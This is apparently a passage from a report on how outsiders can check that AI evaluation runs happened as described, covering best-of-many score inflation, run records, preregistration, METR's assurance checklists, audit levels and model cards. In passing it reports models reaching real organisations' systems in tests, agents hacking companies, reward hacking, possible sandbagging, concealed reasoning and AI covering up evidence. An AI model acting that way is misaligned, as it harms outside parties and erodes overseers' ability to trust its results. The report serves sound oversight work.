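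If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs will on average exceed the true score by 0.56 standard deviations, the best of ten by 1.54 and the best of 27 by 2.0. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, so a developer doesn't need many runs to mislead people.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena in the month before it released Llama 4. To test the effect of submitting several variants, its researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the standard deviation was about 11. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and published only the best score, that score would on average be about two standard deviations, or a little over 20 points,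 too high.

Meta's variants presumably differed, so picking the top scorer would tend to find a better model. Its score would still be too high on average, because luck would have helped it come first. Testing the winner again and publishing only the new score would remove this bias. Nobody outside can say how much Meta gained, because the researchers did not have the private variants' scores. Their simulation doesn't settle this either, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies is the strongest evidence because none of these problems affect it.

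The paper recommends that LMArena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once. LMArena could do this because every test passes through its site, but no outsider counts the runs a developer does on its own computers.

### A set-up that differed from its description

A run can also differ from its description without anyone knowing. In cybersecurity tests that an outside company built for Anthropic, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that models had reached the real systems of three organisations during such tests. The earliest incident was in April.

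The mistake had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and searched 141,006 stored runs. It had identified all three cases by the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected anything.

The search was quick but incomplete. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling records for METR to review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

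Nobody could have discovered the January case in August without stored transcripts, but the transcripts were not enough to prevent the mistake. Comparing the prompt with the description of the test would not have revealed it either, because both stated that there was no internet access. To catch the error earlier, someone had to test the connection before the run or watch the logs during it. Anthropic names both as steps that could have helped. The missed transcripts show that an evaluator also needs a complete index of its runs, so that anyone searching them can tell whether the search covered everything.

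### What a run record should contain

These cases suggest what a record needs if someone who wasn't present is to check the run.

| Part of the record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, with a hash or dated version where possible | Connect the run to a configuration |
| Hashes of the test items, prompts and harness code | Detect changes made between runs or afterwards |
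| Full transcripts, including tool calls | Read what happened and score it again |
| Grader version and instructions | Repeat the original scoring |
| Every attempt, including discarded and unreported ones | Count the runs and apply a different scoring rule |
| Timestamps | Put the plan, the runs and the release in order |
| Network and system logs | Compare the actual environment with its description |

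Evaluators have not agreed on a single format for such records, but they are getting closer. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats across the results they collected, so they created Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database. Each record describes one run, including who ran it, which model they used and how they accessed it, the sampling settings, and how to interpret the score. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers and scores for individual items, and the full tool calls for agents. Software converts logs from three widely used harnesses into this format.

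Some of the database's design choices help check how evaluations were run. Every run gets its own identifier, so two runs with the same settings remain separate entries. Once the database has accepted a record, contributors can't alter it and have to file a correction or retraction instead. The database keeps conflicting results side by side, including both scores for LLaMA 65B. When a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default value.

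But the format requires far fewer fields than the table above, because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results. Many entries come from papers and leaderboards that never published anything more. The automatic validation checks that a record is complete and consistent in form, so an invented score could pass. The format identifies a model by its developer and name, so a record becomes ambiguous if that name is later assigned to a different version. It also assumes that a single model produced the answers. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, a set of comments on the format, one reviewer asks about systems that route requests among several models, and the reply is that support will come later.

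EvalEval, the group behind the database, also asks developers to disclose several settings with their scores: decoding (how the model picks its words), reasoning budget, output length, harness version, context handling, test set and number of attempts. A developer could publish these in a few lines without revealing any test items. The list leaves out how rule-breaking attempts are treated, which made the largest difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

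Evaluators can make a record harder to alter by signing it. A *digital signature* is a string computed from a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If a developer signs the record on the day of the run and gives an outsider a copy of the signature, the developer can't edit the record unnoticed in launch week. The signature also shows that a named party vouched for a specific file, which is useful if contrary evidence emerges, but it doesn't show that the contents are true.

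### Registering the plan beforehand

Preregistration can establish what the evaluator intended to do, which a record made during the run can't, provided the evaluator lodges a dated plan with someone else beforehand. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that reviewers can then distinguish predictions from explanations devised after seeing the data. For a safety test, the plan would state the items, settings, number of runs, grader, grounds for excluding items, and how attempts that break the rules will be treated. If the plan for Model X called for three runs and the model card reports one, a reader can ask about the other two.

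Several proposed standards now cover whether plans were set in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the evaluation's developers made a publicly verifiable plan, including criteria for selecting and excluding tasks, before they built the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered these criteria in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Advance registration would prevent a developer from moving a danger threshold after seeing the score.

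It is less clear how much preregistration helps when experiments are cheap. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) quotes the objection that there is little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". In other fields, the cost of each experiment limits how many versions researchers can try. The paper argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many settings until one works and the final manuscript will show no trace of the search. This is a good argument, but low cost also lets a dishonest developer run the experiments first and register the plan afterwards.

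t is a good reply as far as it goes, but the same low cost lets a dishonest developer do the runs first and register the plan afterwards.

A plan's date is therefore useful only when compared with the date of the first run. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, registered its protocol on a public site and lists its deviations from the plan, which is good practice. It notes that the registration's timestamp precedes the posting of the manuscript, but that alone doesn't establish that the plan came before the analysis. An outside evaluator can offer stronger evidence by registering the plan before the developer grants access to the model, because the evaluator could not have run the test earlier. A developer testing its own model can offer the same evidence only by registering the plan before training has produced the checkpoint.

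Preregistration also can't fix a poor measurement. METR already had a standard policy for attempts that break the rules, and following it gave a figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the policy, the report listed this figure first, but METR still didn't trust it. Evaluators need to be able to depart from a plan when something unexpected happens, as long as they report both the planned result and the change.

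### Records that are unsafe to publish

The main objection to publishing full records is that they contain the test items, which can end up in the training data of later models and raise their scores without any gain in ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Transcripts can also be hazardous. If a model answers questions about making a nerve agent, the record of a thorough test contains instructions for making one. Anthropic had a further reason for withholding most of its transcripts in July, which was to protect the organisations its models had reached.

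Restricting access to the record addresses much of this objection. The developer can publish the settings, the number of runs and a hash of the full record, and give the record only to reviewers who agree to keep it secret. The reviewers can count the attempts, rescore the answers and check that the hash matches. The public then learns whether the published score follows from the record without seeing any test items. If the evaluator also wants to hide the items from the developer, ordinary API access won't work, because the developer's servers receive every prompt. Trask and colleagues propose running such tests inside protected hardware.

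Restricted records still need protection from outsiders. METR (2026) reported that attackers had systematically probed its public systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Each extra copy of a record gives attackers another target, so there is a case for giving the most hazardous records to only one or two reviewers, even though everyone else must then rely on what those reviewers report.

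## What outside evaluators check and what they take on trust

Outside evaluators usually reach a model much as a customer does. Often before launch, the developer gives them an account and an *endpoint*, the API address that receives their requests. They connect their own harness to it, send their own test items and score the answers on their own computers. The weights stay with the developer, whose servers produce every answer.

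### What an endpoint can confirm

Suppose an outside evaluator sends Model X 500 harmful requests and counts 485 refusals, or 97%. The evaluator chose the requests, knows how many runs there were and has the answers, so readers don't have to rely on the developer for any of that. The evaluator knows much less about what happened on the developer's servers.

| Part of the result | What the evaluator knows | What it takes on trust |
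|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact text it sent | Whether the servers added a system prompt |
| Settings | The settings it requested | Whether the servers applied them |
| Runs | Every run it made | How many runs the developer made |
| Scoring | The raw answers and the grader | Little, if it controls the grader |
| Model | The name of the endpoint | Which weights and filters answered |
| Release | Nothing | Whether customers get the same configuration |

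As a replication, the 97% makes the developer's 98% more believable, but it doesn't confirm the developer's own run.

The configuration *r*(*i*; *c*) that a model name *i* leads to depends on the circumstances *c*, including whose account is used and when. An evaluator testing before launch and a customer using the same name afterwards may therefore reach different configurations. The developer could cause this mismatch unintentionally, by leaving a misuse filter on for the evaluator's account or by training the model further after opening the endpoint. In a test of dangerous skills, either mistake would tend to make the model look less capable than it is.

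Evaluators don't have this problem when they can download the weights, because they can hash the files and publish the hash with the score. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks twelve as done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Both companies are Chinese developers that publish the weights of many of their models.

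Government testers also have to know when a system has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists significant changes after deployment as one of the occasions for testing. These include model updates, new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and fine-tuning for a specific field. Anyone can see that a chat product has gained web search, but only the developer may know that a filter has been loosened or that a new checkpoint is running under the old name.

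### Asking the developer to confirm the rest

METR has addressed this problem by writing down its assumptions and asking the developer to confirm them. It first did this for GPT-5 in August 2025, with what it called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results weren't misleading. METR also gathered its own evidence by using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it uncovered many cases of cheating.

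Lucas Sato, answering readers' questions for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what METR had redacted from the public version of that evaluation: additional details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. A minor omission also left readers unsure which model METR had tested. Sato confirmed that it was "gpt-5-thinking", agreed that it would be good to specify this, and noted that OpenAI's system card was clearer on the point.

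In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and published a table of its key assumptions beside a summary of what OpenAI had told it.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or otherwise make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
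| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically |
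| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| METR's assumptions about progress over the next six months were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" from OpenAI and assumed they were true for the assessment. Disclosing this is good practice because it lets readers see which conclusions depend on the statements being true.

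None of the five rows contains an assertion that the endpoint served the model OpenAI was about to release. The third comes closest, because OpenAI's researchers might have noticed if a much weaker checkpoint had given METR lower scores than their own. But this would work only if somebody compared the two sets of scores carefully and the gap was large. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes, which is within that interval, so METR could have received a model much closer to GPT-5 without the score revealing it.

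METR had reason to track versions because it had reviewed failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint of the same model. But it ran the main evaluation through OpenAI's Responses API, which doesn't return a configuration fingerprint, so METR lacked even this unreliable way to detect changes.

METR could test the choices it controlled. Its estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when it removed seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted reward hacking as success. It also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, which seemed to do worse than METR's. These checks make it unlikely that METR's scoring or harness led it to greatly underestimate the model, but they don't show whether the endpoint was serving the right model.

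A written assurance is still better than an unstated assumption, because a company can leave out anything it isn't asked about, but its own staff can recognise a false answer to a specific question. Asking may also prompt the company to check something it would otherwise have taken for granted, as happened at Anthropic.

### Checking the developer's answers

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR examined the argument over about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, a critique by one of its own teams and other internal material.

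METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions, which the review reproduces without Anthropic's answers. One assumption was that no training had aimed to silently reduce a relevant capability. Others were that the model hadn't been seen reasoning about how to do badly on tests, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had observed internally. Several concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out an answer. An evaluator who reads this text for signs of deception needs to know whether the developer has altered it or trained the model to keep certain things out of it.

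Anthropic at first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction also affected METR's assessment, because one of METR's main objections was that the model might have learned not to write down misaligned reasoning. That is more plausible if training discouraged the model from writing it down.

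This was apparently an honest error, and a follow-up question exposed it. METR also tried to guard against misrepresentation. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, and it arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of the review, METR had managed to interview only one employee, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

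One interview is a weak test of a company's answers. If one in five of the employees METR might have interviewed would recognise a particular false answer and say so, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing it and ten would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). These figures assume that METR picks people at random, but a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers would have some influence over who volunteered.

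METR couldn't directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more *effective compute* went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though Anthropic explained how it had produced the figures. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in method. The estimate mattered because part of the argument was that Opus 4 resembled models already known to be safe enough.

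When METR announced the review, it warned that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith about many claims, and that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The review therefore protects well against carelessness but much less against deceit. METR still had a plausible case for relying on it, because it judged the risk from Opus 4 to be low partly on the basis of the model's limited abilities, which it had also measured itself. The same trust would be harder to defend for a model that might be dangerous, because the company would have more to gain from a favourable review.

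Anthropic and METR have continued these reviews. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would speed up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

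The May review shows that METR is willing to disagree publicly with a company that gives it access. But METR questioned what the survey's results could establish, not whether Anthropic had conducted the survey as described.

### The terms of access

By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was giving METR more access and information. METR lists API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version (the name suggests safeguards were removed), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. The term "final checkpoint" improves on the published table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by specifying which model METR tested, but METR's summary doesn't describe any way to confirm this from outside.

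METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review was a check for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

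This right matters for execution checks because evidence of a mismatch would often be non-public. If OpenAI's internal records had shown METR that its endpoint was serving an older checkpoint, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that finding. Readers who see no mention of a mismatch have to trust that METR would have refused to publish a misleading report. That seems likely, but it is a judgement about METR's character.

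Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to better terms for a wider exercise earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running without the company's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.6 Sol updated key claims from the questionnaire behind this exercise. Repeating the same questions lets an evaluator compare a company's answers over time and ask about any that have changed.

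The companies could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR acknowledges several remaining weaknesses. Any company could have silently left the exercise before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact non-public details, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its working relationships, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment.

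If companies can silently withdraw from an outside evaluation, reporting can be selective even when every published sentence is true. Suppose five companies join and the one with the worst findings withdraws. The public would read about four companies and have no reason to suspect there was a fifth. An evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

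METR also relied on each company to identify its most capable internal model. An evaluator can't find out whether a stronger model exists by testing the one it receives through an endpoint.

METR takes no payment for this work, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Working unpaid removes one reason to please a developer, but an evaluator that checks whether a company told the truth still needs that company's cooperation for its next evaluation.

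### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much an outside assessment can establish. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company says and more on evidence they have gathered themselves.

| Level | Evidence available to the auditor | Checks on runs and models | What the auditor still assumes |
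|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months of API access to several versions, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | The auditor's own tests | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access; samples of training and testing logs; staff interviews | Repeating a sample of the company's evaluations; comparing the audited model with the deployed one | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
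| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Continuous automated monitoring for changes in models and deployments | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of weights, deployment settings and facilities | Hardware attestation; several independent audit teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

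AAL-1 can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, as well as dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests. It can't reveal intentional concealment or differences between what the documents describe and what staff do. AAL-2 is the lowest level that directly addresses whether runs took place as reported. Brundage and colleagues expect it to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud or undisclosed training runs.

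Repeating a random sample of evaluations is much better at catching a careless developer than one that has falsified one or two important results. Suppose a developer reports 40 evaluations and an auditor repeats five, chosen at random. If ten of the 40 reports are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 78%. If only two are false, the chance falls to 24%, and the auditor would have to repeat 27 evaluations to raise it to 90%. An auditor can improve the odds by always including the results that decided whether the developer could release the model.

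Brundage and colleagues describe reproduction as a way to verify that the company conducted its evaluations "as described", but a matching score alone can't establish that. An auditor would also need the testing logs available at AAL-2. The auditor could check whether a log's timestamps, attempts and raw answers agree with the published result, and whether the company's computing records show a plausible amount of computation for the run.

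At AAL-2, the auditor would check the model's identity by building a *statistical signature* of the audited model, a summary of how it tends to respond, and comparing it with the deployed model's. The auditor would then have its own evidence on the most important item in the Model X example, whether the public gets the model that was tested, instead of relying on the developer's word. A signature can miss small differences, but it would probably catch gross errors, such as an endpoint connected to the previous generation of a model.

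Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for all developers of the most capable AI systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if companies and funders soon invested heavily. Some of them work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the obstacles well but also stand to gain from demand for audits.

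METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol closely fits AAL-1, because METR had API access to two versions, raw reasoning and written answers. The Frontier Risk Report and the reviews of Anthropic's reports have some features of AAL-2, because they covered practices inside the companies and used internal documents. But the two checks that matter most for confirming that runs took place as reported are repeating a sample of the company's evaluations and comparing the tested model with the deployed one. METR describes neither in its 2025 review of Anthropic's report or in its summaries of the other two exercises. On this question, these assessments are therefore closer to AAL-1, though they go deeper in other respects.

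Higher levels are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. Even an AAL-1 audit, which focuses on one system, covers far more than whether runs took place as reported, so checking only that could cost much less. A developer could sign a statement giving the hash of the weights behind the evaluator's endpoint and, after launch, sign another for the weights in the public product. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer about which weights its servers had loaded, but the evaluator would have a precise claim that later evidence could refute.

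At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to detect deception by a well-resourced company. They suggest unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and destructive tests on samples of hardware, and they compare this level to the verification of arms control treaties. Such measures aren't needed to confirm Model X's refusal rate for an ordinary customer, but they might be justified if two rival governments had agreed to limit what their companies train and each suspected the other of cheating.

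### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works temporarily inside a developer, with access to its staff and systems, but remains employed by an outside organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, describes how OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies over the summer, most seriously the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators.

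In a 9 October statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would announce details in the coming weeks. It restated its commitment to embedding the assessors but did not specify whether they would be able to confirm which model an endpoint served or read the raw logs of evaluation runs. That access would determine how much they could add to the present arrangement, because an embedded evaluator who saw only summaries prepared by the developer's staff would still have to trust that every run was carried out as reported.

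Outsiders have already done some work of this kind. KJZZ reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident. METR's *Updates* describes two further cases. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same with OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

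These visits tested safeguards, not published scores, but they are relevant to execution checks because an evaluator who relies on internal logs needs to know whether the systems that produce them work. An AI agent might alter the logs of its own test, just as a developer might, and then even an evaluator with full access to them could reach the wrong conclusion. In another October post, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing them as critical to security.

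Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for *scheming* (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), argues that tests on the final checkpoint will not be enough to detect it. It wants outsiders to examine how developers trained their models as well. An evaluator doing what Apollo calls a *training-run assessment* could look at intermediate checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals, datasets and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself.

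An assessment like this would involve reading raw records and could also help establish the model's identity. An evaluator who had followed the model through training could confirm how the helpful-only version relates to the released one, but would still need evidence from the production servers to confirm that customers were getting the released version.

METR has proposed working with developers to analyse their internal incidents, including whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour, and to study whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. It also proposed measuring how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, and has since published an assessment of this at Anthropic for October 2026. METR's outline has no separate item for confirming that a developer ran its published evaluations as reported, although someone with access to the incident records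 would be well placed to do so.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them when something is wrong. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside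 safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI maintains that the three researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement in ETV Bharat, it said its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in a public letter about their dismissals. It denied ever firing anyone, including them, for raising safety concerns. It also said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and it did not describe the breach.

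Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling confidential information, and an employee who works closely with an outside evaluator has more opportunities than most to disclose too much. But a company can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. The researchers' accounts come from the people OpenAI dismissed, and OpenAI hasn't given enough detail for anyone to check its version.

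The dismissals could hinder outside evaluation whichever side is right. METR's interviews at Anthropic relied on employees who were willing to talk, and METR found only one such employee in time for its review. According to KJZZ, the three researchers warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. If staff are unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, fewer will volunteer, and a false answer on a checklist is more likely to go unnoticed. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving employees written rules about what they may tell each evaluator.

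Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI said close collaboration with independent safety organisations would remain a core part of its safety work. METR published its joint test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, about two weeks after that exchange. METR didn't give the dates of the three-week test in its short notice, so it may have taken place before the dismissals.

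## How model cards, regulatory filings and release decisions rely on reported runs

Most people who rely on a safety result, including customers and many government officials, have only a document that the developer wrote, whereas an outside evaluator can at least query the model.

In the earlier example, Model X's developer promised extra safeguards if the model solved at least 15 of 100 dangerous tasks. Suppose the testing team gives the model one attempt at each task, keeps the transcripts and counts 12 successes. The result then passes from the team to others in several steps.

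| Stage | What the developer passes on | Who relies on it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 transcripts, each with a mark | The testing team | Anyone with the logs |
| Release decision | The score and a description of the test | The managers who decide | Staff who can open the logs, or invited outsiders |
| Model card | The score and a shorter description | Customers, researchers, other companies | Readers, but only for consistency |
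| Legal disclosure | A summary, which can be the model card itself | Officials and the public | An auditor, where the law provides for one |

The transcripts are the best evidence that the run took place, and they usually stay at the first stage.

### What model cards included in 2025

The STREAM reporting standard lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time.

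The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Different developers left out different things. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion.

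Some of the omissions made scores hard to interpret. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

OpenAI's o3 report gives 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The report named the format it used, so the run wasn't misreported, but a reader who relied on the report would still have underestimated the improvement.

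These counts describe spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and they involve judgement. Two analysts assessed most of the tests separately, all three authors settled the differences, and the companies could object before publication. Reed and colleagues say that reasonable observers could disagree with some ratings, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. The June 2026 audit in *Evaluation Cards* doesn't update the STREAM counts, because it covers public evaluation reporting in general and uses its own framework. Anthropic's recent cards name the configuration tested, which is one of the STREAM criteria.

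### Interpreting a result and proving a run

STREAM was designed to help readers interpret results. Several of its criteria also cover how the evaluation was run, but a description of a run isn't evidence that it happened.

| What STREAM asks the report to state | What would let someone confirm it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version tested | A hash of the weights, tied to the run and to the released model |
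| The safeguards active during the test | The logged configuration of the servers |
| The number of runs | A complete, numbered log of runs |
| How the grader marked the answers | The raw answers and the grader's instructions |
| What would have falsified the conclusion, and whether the developer registered it in advance | A dated plan held by someone else |

A developer could satisfy everything in the left-hand column by inventing a test, complete with a version number, a number of runs and a rate of agreement between graders, and a reader would have no way to tell that it was invented.

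More detail makes carelessly invented results easier to catch, because the details have to be consistent with each other. The Opus 4 report includes a private test with 33 questions. If each answer is either right or wrong and the model takes the test once, the score has to be a multiple of 1/33. Sixteen correct answers give 48% and seventeen give 52%, so a reported score of 50% would have to be a mistake or come from some other procedure. With five runs there are 165 answers, and 82 correct ones round to 50%. A reader needs both the number of questions and the number of runs to do this check, and it won't catch an invented score that is arithmetically possible.

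One STREAM provision comes closer to an execution check. When a developer withholds details for security reasons, it can still get credit if a third party attests to them. Reed and colleagues recommend this for elicitation (the prompts, tools and computation that testers use to bring out a model's abilities). The developer would share the full details with an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the work followed best practice. If that party also examined the logs, it could confirm that the published score came from those logs.

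*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a format for archiving AI agent runs that would suit such a reviewer. The archive has content hashes, numbered entries, and streams of events that software can add to but not rewrite. Each reported number comes with the rule that produced it and a list of the data the rule ignored. For Model X, that list would show whether anyone had dropped failed or interrupted attempts before arriving at the count of 12. A validator checks that the hashes and sequence numbers agree. A developer could still fabricate the whole archive, so the reviewer would also want a copy of the hashes from the day of the run.

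### When a score decides a release

Large developers have published frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams typically assess the model's capabilities in one stage and its safeguards in another. Third parties may confirm the work or add to it. OpenAI likewise describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

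When a decision depends on a threshold, a small grading error can change it. Model X solved 12 tasks and the limit was 15, so if the grader wrongly failed three of the 88 remaining answers, the developer should have added safeguards and didn't. Three wrong marks among the 500 answers in the refusal test would have moved that score by 0.6 points, which probably wouldn't have changed anyone's decision.

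Two decisions that companies made about their own models in 2026 show why it matters whether a company finds that its model has reached a risk threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

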